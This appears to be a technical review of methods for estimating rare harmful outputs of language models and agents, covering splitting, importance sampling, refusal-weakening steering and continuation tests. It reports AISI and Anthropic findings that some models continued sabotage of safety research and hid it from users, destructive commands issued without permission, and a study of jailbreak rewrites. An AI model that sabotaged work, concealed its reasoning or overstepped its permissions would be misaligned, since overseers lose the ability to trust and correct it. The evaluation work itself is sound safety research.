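In the first test, a small model with 33 million parameters wrote children's stories, and the harmful event was a story that a classifier scored as toxic. For one prompt about a girl who finds a strange cabinet, roughly a million ordinary samples gave a reference probability of 1.24 in 100,000. Liu and colleagues compared Weighted Ensemble with Twisted SMC and LMTailRisk, two methods that sample from an altered distribution in which harm is more common and then correct for the change. They used 14,336 samples per estimate for each method and repeated the test with 40 random seeds. The table's figures for direct sampling follow from the reference probability.

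| Method | Average estimate, per 100,000 | Standard deviation, per 100,000 | Estimates of zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct sampling (calculated) | 1.24 | 2.9 | 84% |
| Twisted SMC | 1.37 | 4.3 | 12.5% |
| LMTailRisk | 1.67 | 3.7 | 10.9% |
| Weighted Ensemble, random bins | 2.14 | 7.0 | 91.2% |
| Weighted Ensemble, toxicity score | 1.86 | 4.8 | 5.9% |
| Weighted Ensemble, hidden states then toxicity score | 1.29 | 2.0 | 2.9% |

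The last version sorted partial stories by the model's hidden states (the numbers it computes internally as it processes text) and switched to the toxicity score at the eighth checkpoint. Direct sampling would need about 2.2 times as many samples to match this version's precision, compared with 69 times as many in the ideal case. The versions with random bins or the toxicity score alone did worse than direct sampling.

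The average estimates are weak evidence about which method is best. The reference probability rests on about 13 toxic stories, so its relative error is about 28%. Even the most precise version's average over 40 seeds has a relative error of roughly 25%, so it came within 4% of the reference partly by luck. That version's lower standard deviation is better evidence in its favor. A single estimate is still unreliable, because the standard deviation is larger than the probability being estimated.

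The second test used larger models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark. Each estimate used 1,024 samples and was compared with a reference probability based on 10,000. For three categories of request to the Llama model, Weighted Ensemble with hidden states gave average estimates of 2.2% for disinformation (reference 2.6%), 3.2% for hate or harassment (reference 3.8%), and 0.31% for illegal goods (reference 0.25%). These were closer to the reference than the averages from the other two methods. Twisted SMC never found a harmful response in the illegal goods category.

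But none of these probabilities is very small, and direct sampling with 1,024 samples would have done about as well in two of the three categories. Its standard deviation would have been 0.50 percentage points for disinformation and 0.60 for hate or harassment, compared with 0.52 and 0.76 for Weighted Ensemble. Weighted Ensemble was clearly more precise only for illegal goods, at 0.07 against 0.16, and these figures come from just five repeats. The experiments don't show how much splitting helps with very rare harm in larger models.

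Weighted Ensemble has a clearer advantage when the definition of harm changes after the test. In another story task, Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold, which raised the reference probability from 4.4 to 28.9 per 100,000. Using the stories already generated, Weighted Ensemble with hidden states gave an estimate of 28.5, compared with 11.3 for Twisted SMC and 12.1 for LMTailRisk. The other two methods had mostly sampled stories that were toxic under the old definition and rarely produced the milder ones that the new definition added. Weighted Ensemble draws every token from the original model, so the old weights remain valid for any new definition.

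Splitting does not correct the judge's mistakes, so false alarms can still outnumber real cases when harm is very rare. The story task avoids this problem only because a story counts as toxic whenever the classifier scores it as toxic.

### The best progress score is the unknown probability

Ideally, testers would group partial runs by their harm probability h, so that every run in a bin would be equally dangerous and copying one instead of another would add no error. But testers don't know h in advance, because its value at the start of a run is the failure rate they are trying to measure.

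Twisted SMC has the same circularity. In *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024) explain that sampling exactly from texts with a certain outcome requires partial texts that are already distributed like the beginnings of such texts. For harm, that means weighting each partial text by h.

A progress score is useful even if it is a poor estimate of h, as long as it separates dangerous partial runs from safe ones. A score that is ten times too high everywhere would produce the same bins. Mistakes in the score make the estimate less precise but do not bias it, whereas a tester who reported the score itself as the harm probability would include every error in the result.

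Liu and colleagues begin with the model's hidden states because these can contain information about where a response is heading. The judge's score of the text so far measures only how harmful the text already is, which reveals little in the first few words of a story. They sort similar hidden states into the same bin and give every occupied bin about the same number of copies, so they don't need to know which bin is dangerous. The method needs no examples of harm, but it needs access to the model's internals. Testers who can reach a model only through an online service would have to use the judge's score or another model's representation of the text.

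Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SCARCE*, also score texts by hidden states, but take them from the judge. They studied conversations in which one model repeatedly rewrites a harmful request to get past another model's safeguards. The score measures how far a response lies along the direction in which the judge's hidden states vary most. A high score does not always mean that the attack worked, so they correct the result:

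P(successful attack) = P(high score) × precision/recall

Precision is the share of high-scoring responses that really are successful attacks, and recall is the share of successful attacks that score high.

The researchers' estimates differed from the reference probabilities by 2.6% on average, although the references were uncertain by about 28%. This is weaker evidence about rare harm than it seems, because the attacks succeeded 5% to 25% of the time at each turn. The probabilities became small only when the researchers multiplied them by an assumed share of attackers among all users, such as 1 in 1,000.

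The correction also brings back part of the original problem, because measuring precision and recall requires labeled examples of successful attacks from the population under study, and a tester with enough of those could count them directly. When Wang, Dong and colleagues fitted the correction on one kind of attack and applied it to another, the error was about 42%. After they refitted it on the new attacks, the error fell to 2.9%.

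They also prove that, under their assumptions, there is at most a 5% chance that the estimate is 20 or more times too high. There is no matching limit on how far it can be too low, and an underestimate is the more dangerous error in a safety test.

### Raising the severity threshold over prompts

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes RARETRAP, a system that scores only finished responses, so it doesn't need to predict where a partial one is heading. RARETRAP varies the prompt and, for most models, always chooses the most likely token, so each prompt gives only one response and the system measures rare inputs rather than rare outputs.

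RARETRAP sends 1,000 random prompts to the tested model and scores the severity of each response. Each prompt starts as 200 random numbers, which a fixed procedure turns into 40 tokens using a second model's vocabulary. In the main test, severity was the length of the response, and the harmful event was a response of at least 20,000 tokens, which wastes computing power. RARETRAP keeps the prompts that produced the longest 10% of responses and makes small random changes to the numbers behind them. It accepts a change only if the new response is still above the length cutoff for that 10%. Each further level of this process takes 900 new queries and multiplies the estimated probability of the harmful event by 0.1. The process stops when enough responses reach 20,000 tokens.

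For Claude Sonnet 4.6 with high reasoning effort, the thresholds rose from 878 tokens to 1,719, then 8,118, then 20,000. After 3,700 queries, the estimated probability of reaching the last threshold was about 1 in 3,000. The same number of random prompts would have produced only about one response that long on average, too few for a useful estimate. For GPT-5.4, the probability was 1.3%.

Eshra and colleagues compared RARETRAP with direct sampling in four settings. In each setting, the average of five RARETRAP estimates fell within the 95% interval from direct sampling. They claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities that these comparisons covered. Splitting wasn't necessary in 16 of the 40 tests on open models, because at least 10% of the first 200 prompts produced the event.

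The probabilities depend heavily on how RARETRAP builds the prompts. Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 9B produced overlong responses 54.5% of the time when it supplied the vocabulary for its own prompts, but 0.9% of the time when a small Qwen model supplied it. Eshra and colleagues therefore present their figures as a way to compare models on the same prompts, not as estimates of how often users would see the problem.

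RARETRAP's solution to the circularity relies on severity coming in degrees. For example, a prompt that produces 8,000 tokens may be a small change away from one that produces 20,000. If a model either reveals a password or doesn't, almost every response has the same severity, so a tester can't raise the threshold in steps. The tester could score how close each response came to revealing the password, but would then need a progress score again.

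### Splitting inside the model

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, get a graded score from the model's own calculations. Like Wu and Hilton, they study how often a particular token is the model's first choice when the input is random. Their progress score is the target token's score minus the highest score of any other token. The rare event happens when this difference reaches zero.

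Their method, GA-AMLS, searches over activations instead of actual inputs. These activations are the 512 numbers that the model computes just before it scores the possible next tokens. The researchers fit a probability distribution to the activations that ordinary inputs produce. They then raise the threshold level by level, moving the surviving activations in small steps that tend towards values more typical of that distribution. Small steps are possible because activations vary continuously, whereas replacing even one word in a prompt can be a large change.

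Tests of GA-AMLS covered models with one, two and four layers and tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Methods that search for inputs that produce a given token often found none for the rarest tokens, so they estimated a probability of zero. An earlier method, QLD, combines parts of different activations as if they were independent. It avoided zeros but tended to overestimate the probabilities, especially for the rarest tokens. GA-AMLS had less bias than QLD, but its errors varied more from token to token.

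Which method is better depends on how much worse it is to underestimate a risk than to overestimate it. Parulekar and Liu propose a loss that makes this choice explicit. For a true probability p and an estimate p̂, it is

∫ (t − p)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, from t = p to t = p̂

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero. The setting α controls the asymmetry between the losses for underestimates and overestimates. If ε is negligible and α is 1.5, an estimate ten times too low gives the same loss as one ten times too high. At α = 2, the low estimate gives 4.8 times the loss of the high one, or about 26 times if both are off by a factor of 100.

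At α = 1.5, GA-AMLS beat QLD on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with it on the two-layer model. At α = 2, QLD did better because it tends to overestimate, which helped it avoid the most heavily penalized errors. A tester who wants to rule out a catastrophe might therefore prefer QLD, while one choosing which of many small risks to investigate might prefer GA-AMLS.

A poor fit to the activations biases the result, unlike a poor progress score. GA-AMLS measures the probability under the fitted distribution, and Parulekar and Liu trace some severe underestimates to a poor fit in that distribution's extremes. Some of the activations the method finds may not correspond to any possible text. The models tested are also tiny by current standards, and a single token is a much simpler event than a harmful action.

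### Applying splitting to agents that use tools

None of these experiments involved an agent that takes several actions with tools. Weighted Ensemble and RARETRAP measured single responses, and GA-AMLS measured single tokens. The 20-turn conversations in the SCARCE study come closest, but the tested model only wrote text.

Weighted Ensemble could work on agents without changes to its mathematics, because the argument that it is unbiased does not depend on what happens between checkpoints. A tester would extend each run by an action instead of a few tokens and copy the environment along with the text. With 1,000 partial runs, the tester would have to restore about 1,000 environments at every checkpoint. At the speeds that Dong and colleagues measured for virtual machines, restoring them one at a time would take two to four hours over 20 checkpoints. That delay may be acceptable for an agent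 that needs several minutes per action.

Finding a progress score is likely to be harder. The database example has natural stages, and with 1,000 partial runs at each, the ideal calculation gives a relative error of 12%. Direct sampling would need about 7,000 full runs to match that. But if the agent reaches the first stage, connecting to the live database, in only 1 of 1,000 runs, then on average just one of the first 1,000 runs gets there, and the relative error is at least 100% whatever happens later. The tester needs a score that identifies which runs are becoming more likely to make that mistake before they make it. If a single unlikely token causes the mistake, no such score exists, because all the runs are equally likely to make it until then.

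Warning systems that learn from recorded runs, such as SafetyDrift and TRACES, could supply progress scores for agents. But a score that ranks risks in the wrong order can make splitting worse than direct sampling, as the random bins did in the story task. SafetyDrift's risk levels were in the wrong order when its data mixed different kinds of task, so a tester who used them as a progress score across all tasks could copy many of the safer runs.

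## Sampling from an altered model and correcting for the change

Splitting methods such as Weighted Ensemble draw every token from the original model. Importance sampling changes the model itself. Testers make a version in which harm is common, sample from that, and weight each harmful run by how likely it was in the original:

estimate = (1/N) × Σ [P(y)/Q(y)] × label(y)

y is a run, P(y) is its probability in the original model, Q(y) is its probability in the altered model, and the label is the 1 or 0 the judge gave it. The sum covers the N sampled runs. To get P(y), the tester feeds the finished text to the original model and multiplies the probabilities that model assigns to each token. The estimate is right on average as long as the altered model could produce every harmful run that the original could.

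Suppose the probability that an agent leaks a customer's file by emailing it to a stranger is 0.00001 in the original model and 0.1 in the altered model. Each leak sampled from the altered model then counts as 0.00001/0.1 = 0.0001. If 10 of 100 samples contain a leak, the estimate is (10 × 0.0001)/100 = 0.00001, which equals the original probability. The relative standard error is about 30%, and sampling directly from the original model would take about 1.1 million samples for the same precision.

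The variance has two sources, which Yang and colleagues separate as follows:

variance = (p²/N) × [(1 − r)/r + D/r]

where p is the failure rate, r is the share of the altered model's runs that are harmful, and D is the relative variance of the weights among those harmful runs. An ideal altered model would produce only harmful runs, in the same proportions as the original. Then r would be 1 and D would be 0, and a single sample would give p exactly. In the email example D is 0, so all the error comes from luck in the number of leaks.

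### A route the altered model misses

Now suppose the agent can also leak the file by posting it on a public website, and the original model does this as often as it emails the file. The true failure rate is then 0.00002. If the altered model posts the file only once in a billion runs, 100 samples will almost certainly contain about ten emails and no posts. The estimate will be about 0.00001, half the true rate.

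Nothing in the sample shows that the estimate is half the true value. All ten weights are equal, so the relative error appears to be 30%. With 10,000 samples, it would appear to be 3%, but the estimate would be just as wrong. The formula is right on average only because, about once in ten million such tests, one of the 100 samples is a post. That post has a weight of 10,000 and raises the estimate to 100, which is impossible for a probability.

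Testers often check importance sampling with the effective sample size, which falls when a few weights dominate. Yang and colleagues warn that it can stay high no matter how badly the altered model covers routes nobody has sampled. A better check is to calculate the weight of a harmful run that the original model produced. A post would have a weight 100 million times that of an email, which would expose the problem. But this check requires an example of the missing kind of harm. Testers can also build altered models in several ways and compare their estimates. If the estimates disagree, the higher one deserves more attention, because missing a route usually makes an estimate too low.

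Drawing half the runs from the original model limits how much a single post can distort the estimate. Q(y) is then the average of the run's probabilities in the two models, so no weight can exceed 2. However, the original model still posts the file only once in 100,000 runs, so a small test will probably miss it.

### Weakening refusals

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses activation steering to make altered models. Steering changes the numbers a model computes internally as it writes. The difference between the average of these numbers over 128 harmful requests and their average over 128 harmless ones gives a direction associated with refusing. Partly removing this direction makes the model refuse less, without any training.

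Strong steering produces more harmful answers, but the original model may hardly ever write them. Angell and colleagues therefore mixed the steered and original models' next-token probabilities, and switched back to the original model after a set number of tokens. Tokens after the switch are sampled with the original model's probabilities, so they don't affect the weight. They chose the steering strength, mixture and switching point using a tenth of the requests.

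The experiment covered five models and 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT. As a reference, the researchers sampled 10,000 responses per request at temperature 1. When Llama-3.1-8B always picked the most likely token, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully, but 74% of them got at least one harmful response in 10,000 samples. For Phi-4, the figures were 1.0% and 27%. The judge's mistakes could account for some of the responses labeled harmful. With a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000, the judge would label at least one response harmful for 63% of requests even if every response were safe.

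Importance sampling roughly matched the references with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, including at probabilities near 0.0001. The evidence is weakest at those low probabilities, because a reference of 0.0001 is based on a single harmful response. The comparison also left out requests with a reference of zero, and a request with a true probability of 0.00003 would have a reference of zero 74% of the time.

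Angell and colleagues also tested two models on 20 ordinary requests that invited flattery and 20 that invited made-up facts. Importance sampling did at least as well as direct sampling at every sample size, and it helped more with flattery, the rarer of the two behaviors. Activation steering requires access to the model's internals, as does sorting partial texts by hidden states.

### Training a model towards the rare event

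Yang and colleagues' method, Iterative Unalignment, trains the altered model instead of steering it. At each of 300 steps, the current altered model writes 128 texts. The training then changes the model to increase

S − λR

S is a signal that should rise as the event becomes more likely. R is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' next-token probabilities, summed over the text, so it penalizes moving away from the original model. The training raises λ when the weights become too uneven and lowers it when they are more even than necessary.

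The researchers needed events rare enough to be a real test but with probabilities they could verify. Most of their 319 events were the appearance of a particular token in a short text, such as "Sorceress" in a continuation of "Once upon a time". To calculate a reference probability without waiting for the token to appear, they had the original model write ordinary texts and recorded the probability it gave the target token at each step. Adding up these probabilities in each text until the token first appears, then averaging the sums over all texts, gives an unbiased estimate of the event's probability. If the model gives the token a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ at each of 50 steps, the sum for that text is 5 × 10⁻⁹.

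About a million texts gave a reference probability for every token in the vocabulary. One token had a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁹, so a million texts would contain it only 0.004 times on average, but the relative error for it was just 0.74%. Here, measuring how close each run came to an event works far better than counting events. This could help with the earlier problem of a single unlikely token deciding whether an agent does harm, because a tester who knows which token matters can read its probability directly. The method doesn't extend easily to most harmful actions, because they can begin in many ways and depend on what follows.

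Yang and colleagues measured how many samples each method needed for its estimate to fall within a factor of ten of the reference 95% of the time. For 50-token texts by GPT-2 Small and events between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million, Iterative Unalignment needed about 1,100 samples and direct sampling about 92 million. Even including training, Iterative Unalignment used 949 times less compute. It used over 800 times less at all three text lengths, even when the researchers required more accuracy. With only 128 samples after training, estimates for GPT-2's events below 1 in 10 million typically fell within a factor of 15.

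The savings were smaller for events with several parts:

| Event in a ten-token text by GPT-2 Small | Probability | Direct sampling's cost, relative to Iterative Unalignment |
|---|---|---|
| "the", "was", "and", in that order | 0.0026 | 0.017 times |
| "a", "the", "king", in that order | 0.000030 | 1.4 times |
| "the", "was", "connect", in that order | 0.0000013 | 35 times |
| "the", "was", "connect", in any order | 0.0000037 | 11 times |

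In the top row, the method took about 59 times as much compute as direct sampling once training was included. The events that could occur in any order were harder because the altered model had to cover every order. An agent could probably reach a harmful action by many more routes than there were orders here.

The researchers also knew exactly which words to train towards. For an agent that gains extra permissions and then deletes data, they suggest using the delete command as the signal, because the harm can't happen without it. A signal that is too broad wastes samples on harmless runs, while one that is too narrow, such as a single spelling of the command, can miss a way the harm could happen.

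### Editing texts towards the rare event

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, leave the model unchanged and alter how they sample from it. Their method, transition path sampling, comes from physics. It cuts a finished text at a random point, has the model rewrite the rest, and accepts or rejects the new version according to a rule that favors extreme scores. After many edits, a text y with score φ(y) appears with a probability proportional to

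P(y) × exp(−λφ(y))

where λ controls how strongly the sampling favors high or low scores. The researchers run this at several values of λ and combine the results. P(y) cancels out of the weights, which depend only on the score, so they don't multiply from token to token.

The researchers estimated how often a small model trained on children's stories writes text that is very hard to read, as measured by a standard readability formula. With about 400 million tokens for each method, they could use edited samples to estimate probabilities orders of magnitude lower than direct sampling could measure. Some of the lowest estimates changed by nearly their full value when the researchers doubled the number of edits, so those estimates are accurate only to within an order of magnitude.

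Unexpectedly, some of the samples that scored as hardest to read repeated the syllable "ru" dozens of times, and the model gave these texts a fairly high probability. A tester who had trained an altered model to write long, complicated sentences could easily have missed them.

Yang and colleagues tested this method on their own events and found that it failed on the rarer ones. For two tokens with probabilities of 6.2 × 10⁻⁴ and 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, it estimated 6.0 × 10⁻⁴ and 7.4 × 10⁻⁶. For three rarer tokens, with probabilities of 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ or less, it never produced the token and so estimated zero. Iterative Unalignment's estimates were within about 36% of the reference values for all five tokens, and it used slightly less compute.

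The comparison doesn't settle which approach is better. Yang and colleagues used the same ten untuned values of λ for every event, and these barely changed what the model wrote. The most common of the five tokens appeared in 0.10% of the edited texts and 0.06% of ordinary ones. Stronger settings might have produced the rarer tokens, but they might also have made the sampling keep returning a few similar texts.

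### Extrapolating from blended models

One shortcut avoids weights. The tester blends the original model with a less safe version by averaging the scores they give each token, then measures the harm rate of several blends that often cause harm. If the logarithm of the harm rate falls in a straight line as the original model's share grows, extending the line to 100% gives the original's harm rate.

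In the email example, the altered model's rate is 0.1. The rate would be about 0.01 for a blend with a 25% share of the original model, 0.001 at 50%, and 0.00001 at 100%. When one token decides the outcome and harm is rare, the line is almost exactly straight, because averaging token scores averages the logarithms of the odds. For longer responses, the line isn't guaranteed to be straight.

Extrapolation magnifies sampling error even when the line is perfectly straight. If the tester takes 1,000 samples from the altered model and 1,000 from the 25% blend, the extrapolated rate would typically be off by a factor of about 3.6. The estimate is still useful, since 2,000 direct samples would almost certainly contain no leak.

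Missed routes cause a larger problem. Blends close to the altered model leak the file almost entirely by email, so extrapolating the line gives 0.00001 even if the original model also posts the file on a website. If the original posted it with a probability of 0.0001, the true leak rate would be 11 times the extrapolated one. Importance sampling would correct this mistake with enough samples, but extrapolating from more samples of the same blends would only make the wrong answer look more precise. The tester can look for a bend in the line by measuring blends closer to the original, though each measurement there takes more samples.

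### Why long runs make the weights unstable

The weight of a run is the product of the ratios P/Q for all the tokens the agent wrote, so small differences between the models compound. Suppose the ratios vary by about 10% from token to token, independently. Over 100 tokens, 1,000 harmful samples are equivalent to about 370 equally weighted ones. Over 1,000 tokens, they are equivalent to less than one, and a few enormous weights dominate the estimate. A typical weight is then about 1/150 of the average, so most estimates are too low and a few are far too high.

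An agent may write 10,000 tokens in a run, but Yang and colleagues' texts had at most 50. Angell and colleagues tested single responses from models that don't reason before answering, and they only sketch how to extend the method to several turns. For a reasoning model, the weight would have to cover both the reasoning and the answer. The probability of text from tools and users cancels out of the weight if the same environment or simulated user responds to both models.

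Testers can reduce the instability by altering the model only at a few decisive moments. If an agent can reach the live database only through one connection message, testers could use the altered model for that message and the original everywhere else. The weight would then depend on perhaps 50 tokens instead of 10,000. But testers would have to know which moments are decisive.

Twisted sequential Monte Carlo, which *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* applied to language models in 2024, deals with the weights during the run. Like splitting, it copies some partial texts and drops others, but it chooses them by weight. After each new token, a partial text gets the weight

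[P(token)/Q(token)] × ψ(after)/ψ(before)

where the "twist" ψ is a learned guess at the harm probability h. Averaging these weights at each step and multiplying the averages gives an estimate that, as with splitting, is unbiased even if ψ is a poor guess.

But in Yang and colleagues' tests on ten rare tokens, a version that estimated ψ by looking two tokens ahead was only 0.87 times as efficient as direct sampling. Repeated copying had filled the sample with near-duplicates of a few promising beginnings. Learning a better ψ for a yes-or-no harm requires examples of that harm, which testers lack when it is very rare.

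### What an altered model reveals about closeness

Importance sampling gives the failure rate, but its harmful samples can also show which earlier states were dangerous. By Bayes' rule,

h(s) = p × (share of harmful runs that pass through s)/(share of all runs that pass through s)

In the earlier database example, p is 0.01. Every harmful run passes through the state in which the agent has written the delete command, and 2% of all runs do, so h is 0.01 × 1/0.02 = 0.5. If harm is too rare to observe directly, a tester can use weighted samples from the altered model to estimate p and the share of harmful runs that pass through a given state, and ordinary samples to estimate the share of all runs that do. Suppose p is 0.00001, every harmful run starts by connecting to the live database, and 1 in 1,000 ordinary runs connects to it. Then h is 0.01 after connecting, and the tester has found near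 misses at that level without restarting the agent. A missed route to harm would distort this result too.

Researchers can also use an altered model to measure the smallest change that would cause harm. If they measure the change in the model's behavior by Kullback–Leibler divergence, the smallest change that makes harm certain is ln(1/p), where p is the failure rate. This is 4.6 for a failure rate of 1 in 100 and 11.5 for 1 in 100,000, so it gives the same information as the failure rate. The amount of steering needed gives different information, because two models with the same failure rate may need different amounts. It might indicate how easily later training could make a model unsafe, but none of these studies tested that.

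Changing the request can matter as much as changing the model. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, reword 309 of the harmful requests 25 times each without trying to get past the safeguards. One request asked how to make someone feel inferior because of their gender. Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful response rose from 5 × 10⁻¹² to 0.0015 when the request asked for ways to belittle someone instead.

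Direct sampling supports the high estimates. In a test of 100 requests, 11% of the original requests got at least one harmful response from Llama-3.1-8B in 100 samples, compared with 61% of the rewordings with the highest importance-sampling estimates. The lowest estimates are much less certain, because even 10,000 safe responses would only put an upper bound of 0.03% on the probability. An estimate as low as 5 × 10⁻¹² could also come from an altered model that missed the kinds of harmful response the original model usually gives.

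## Starting the model partway through a harmful course of action

In a continuation evaluation, testers start an unaltered model in a situation where harm is already under way, rather than altering the model to make harm common. For example, they can give an agent the record of a half-finished task in which someone has begun to sabotage the work, then watch what it does next.

The probability that a run passes through a state s and then ends in harm is

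r(s) × h(s)

where r(s) is the probability that a run reaches s, and h(s) is the harm probability from there. In the earlier database example, 2% of runs reach the point where the agent has written the delete command, and half of those go on to send it, so 1% of all runs end in harm. A continuation evaluation would measure the 50% but not the 2%.

If harm can begin in several ways, the failure rate is the sum of r(s) × h(s) over the states in which it begins. Testers who write the starting states replace the true values of r(s) with their own mix. Suppose half of a test's starting records contain crude sabotage, which the agent continues 1% of the time, and half contain subtle sabotage, which it continues 13% of the time. The test result is 7%, but if the agent meets only subtle sabotage in deployment, the right figure is 13%.

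### AISI's sabotage tests

In April 2026, AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* reported tests of four Claude models acting as research agents inside AI companies. The 297 scenarios differed in the purpose of the research, its methods, and whether it threatened the tested model's continued operation. The agent had to complete each task without human help. Language models graded the runs, and people reviewed the grades.

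In one test, the agent began each task from scratch and had an opportunity to sabotage it. None of the four models did so. The automatic judge flagged a few runs, but the reviewers attributed these flags to the judge's errors.

For the continuation test, a separate model wrote realistic records of an agent sabotaging safety research. The researchers cut these records at various points and gave the tested model the part before the cut as the history of its task. They then checked whether the model reported and corrected the sabotage or actively continued it. AISI repeated the test in June for the *System Card* (2026), the safety report Anthropic published with Mythos 5.

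| Model | Continued sabotage, April | Continued sabotage, June | Hid it, April | Hid it, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 3% | | 5% | |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 4% | | 8% | |
| Opus 4.7 | 0% | 1% | | 15% |
| Opus 4.8 | | 1% | | 0% |
| Mythos Preview | 7% | 2% | 65% | 68% |
| Mythos 5 | | 14% | | 69% |

The last two columns cover only cases in which the model continued the sabotage and the record it was given included reasoning about sabotage. They show how often the model's private reasoning did not match what it presented to the user, for instance when it reasoned about sabotage and then described its work as benign. AISI does not know why Mythos Preview did this so much more often than the two older models. It may have copied the behavior from the record, since a record that includes a saboteur's private reasoning may also show the saboteur hiding it.

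The rates depend on the test as well as the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview reports that an early version continued sabotage in 12% of cases and a later version in 7%. In June, the released model did so in only 2%, but AISI had also made the scenarios more realistic, so the June figures are comparable with each other but not with those for April. Even in June, AISI compared a pre-release version of Mythos 5 with released versions of the other three models, so some of the gap might have closed before Mythos 5 was released. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reported that AISI did not get to test the next version, Mythos 5.1, before its release in September.

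The test also counts only cases where the agent actively continues the sabotage. An agent that finishes the task without adding to the sabotage or mentioning it leaves the damage in place. If the harmful event is defined as the company ending up with compromised research, the probability of harm from these states could be well above 7%.

### From 7% to a total risk

Suppose an agent that starts partway through sabotage continues it 7% of the time. If the agent reaches that point in 1 of every 10 runs, it continues sabotage in 7 of every 1,000 runs. If it reaches that point in 1 of every 10 million runs, it continues sabotage in 7 of every billion. The second risk is a million times smaller, but the continuation test gives the same 7% result for both.

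AISI's other test, which found no sabotage in 297 scenarios, helps narrow the range. If each scenario contributed one independent run, this result puts an upper bound of about 1% on how often the model starts sabotage. At a 7% continuation rate, at most about 7 in 10,000 runs would contain sabotage that the model both started and continued. This bound holds only for tasks like those in the test, and only if the model behaves the same way whether or not it suspects it is being tested.

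The agent could also inherit sabotage that it didn't start. Suppose 1 in 10 of its tasks comes half-finished from another agent, and 1 in 1,000 of those already contains sabotage. The agent would meet sabotage in 1 of every 10,000 tasks and, if it continued 7% of the time, would continue it in 7 of every million. A company could use its own records to estimate how often tasks are handed over and how often those tasks contain sabotage, but AISI's tests measure neither.

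### Is a high continuation rate a sign of closeness?

Someone who reads the 7% as a sign of how close Mythos Preview is to sabotaging research relies on three premises:

1. Deployed agents sometimes find themselves partway through sabotage.
2. Once there, the model would act as it did in the test, even though another model wrote the history.
3. Models that continue sabotage more readily also start it more readily.

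If the first two premises are true, 7% is the average probability of harm across states that can really occur, but the probability may differ greatly between those states. The model might have a 7% chance of continuing from every record, or it might always continue from 7% of the records and never from the rest. Restarting it several times from each record would distinguish these cases. The third premise is needed only to claim that a model with a higher continuation rate is more likely to sabotage research on its own.

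None of the models started the sabotage in testing, so the first premise is doubtful if a model can only reach such a state by starting the sabotage itself. Researchers at Anthropic similarly argue that when a model behaves badly in an invented situation during an audit, how much the result matters depends on whether a similar situation could plausibly arise in deployment.

The best reply to the objection that a model would never have written the earlier steps itself is that agents do inherit one another's work. AISI gives the example of a research team that uses several models, one of which takes over a task from another. Some products already hand over conversations automatically. Fable 5 is the public version of Mythos 5, with extra safeguards. When those safeguards block a request in Anthropic's apps, Opus 4.8 answers instead, in a conversation that Fable 5 may have partly written. This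 doesn't show that such conversations contain sabotage, only that a model may have to continue text it would never have written.

AISI's comments in Anthropic's June report add some ways a model could get into such a state by itself. It might begin a task while the user's intentions are unclear and learn only later that they are harmful. A small misdeed might grow into a larger one, or a particular context might change how the model behaves. AISI also suggests that one misbehaving copy of a model could spread its behavior by writing harmful histories for other copies to continue.

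The main doubt about the second premise is that the model may be imitating the text before it. Language models learn by predicting how texts continue, and a record full of sabotage is likely to continue with more. Kirk, Souly and colleagues, who describe the April tests in a paper of the same name, also measured "prefill awareness", the ability to recognize that earlier text in a run came from somewhere else. It was low in all four models, so they seldom noticed that the history was not their own. This makes the test situation more like one they had reached themselves, but it does not rule out imitation, because a model can imitate its own earlier text too.

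Some evidence points to a general tendency to go along with inserted text. In a separate audit, Anthropic inserted harmful messages in the model's own voice and scored how badly it behaved afterwards. Mythos 5 did worse than Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8, as it had in AISI's test. But Sonnet 4.6 also did worse than Mythos Preview, even though it had continued sabotage less often than Mythos Preview in AISI's April test. Susceptibility to inserted text therefore probably explains only part of the continuation rate.

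If the harmful history could really occur, a model that continues the sabotage by imitating earlier steps is still a concern, because the damage is the same. Imitation makes the result less reliable when a tester wants to know what the model would do after taking the first step itself. The test could overestimate or underestimate how likely the model is to continue, since inserted sentences had less effect than sentences the model generated itself in the blackmail experiments by Macar and colleagues.

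The third premise has the least support. A model has to come up with the idea of sabotage to start it, but can continue it by going along with sabotage already under way. Mythos 5 had the highest continuation rate in June but did not sabotage any research unprompted. Anthropic called Mythos Preview's result disappointing but thought it "a fairly narrow weakness", because other measures of the model's behavior had improved. AISI thinks models that continue sabotage may be more likely to start it in untested situations, but says the relationship is unclear.

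AISI's results cannot settle the question because none of the models started sabotage. To look for a correlation, researchers would need a kind of harm that models start at different, measurable rates.

### Restarting just before a dangerous step

Destructive commands are one such kind of harm. Anthropic searched its employees' sessions with Claude Code, its coding agent, for cases in which a model had deleted files, killed other people's running jobs or taken similar actions without permission. It cut each record just before the destructive action and let models continue from there. A deployed agent had reached each of these states, so the doubt about the first premise doesn't apply.

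In the tests in Anthropic's April report, each model took one action per restart. Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 each chose a destructive action less than half the time, even though every record had originally continued with one. Many of the original actions were therefore not the model's usual choice at that point. The June tests allowed up to eight actions, and another model simulated the results of most commands. Mythos 5 was about as likely as Mythos Preview to do something destructive, and both were more likely to do so than Opus 4.8.

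Choosing states this way makes the model that produced the records look worse than it is. Suppose a model could give a destructive command at many moments. At 90% of them it does so 1% of the time, and at the other 10% it does so half the time. Its average rate is 5.9%, but about 85% of its destructive commands come from the second group. If testers restart it only at moments when it gave the command, they will measure a rate of about 43%. Another model with the same average rate, but with its moments of high risk unrelated to the first model's, would give the command in only 5.9% of restarts from those records, so it would seem about seven times safer even though the two models' average rates are equal.

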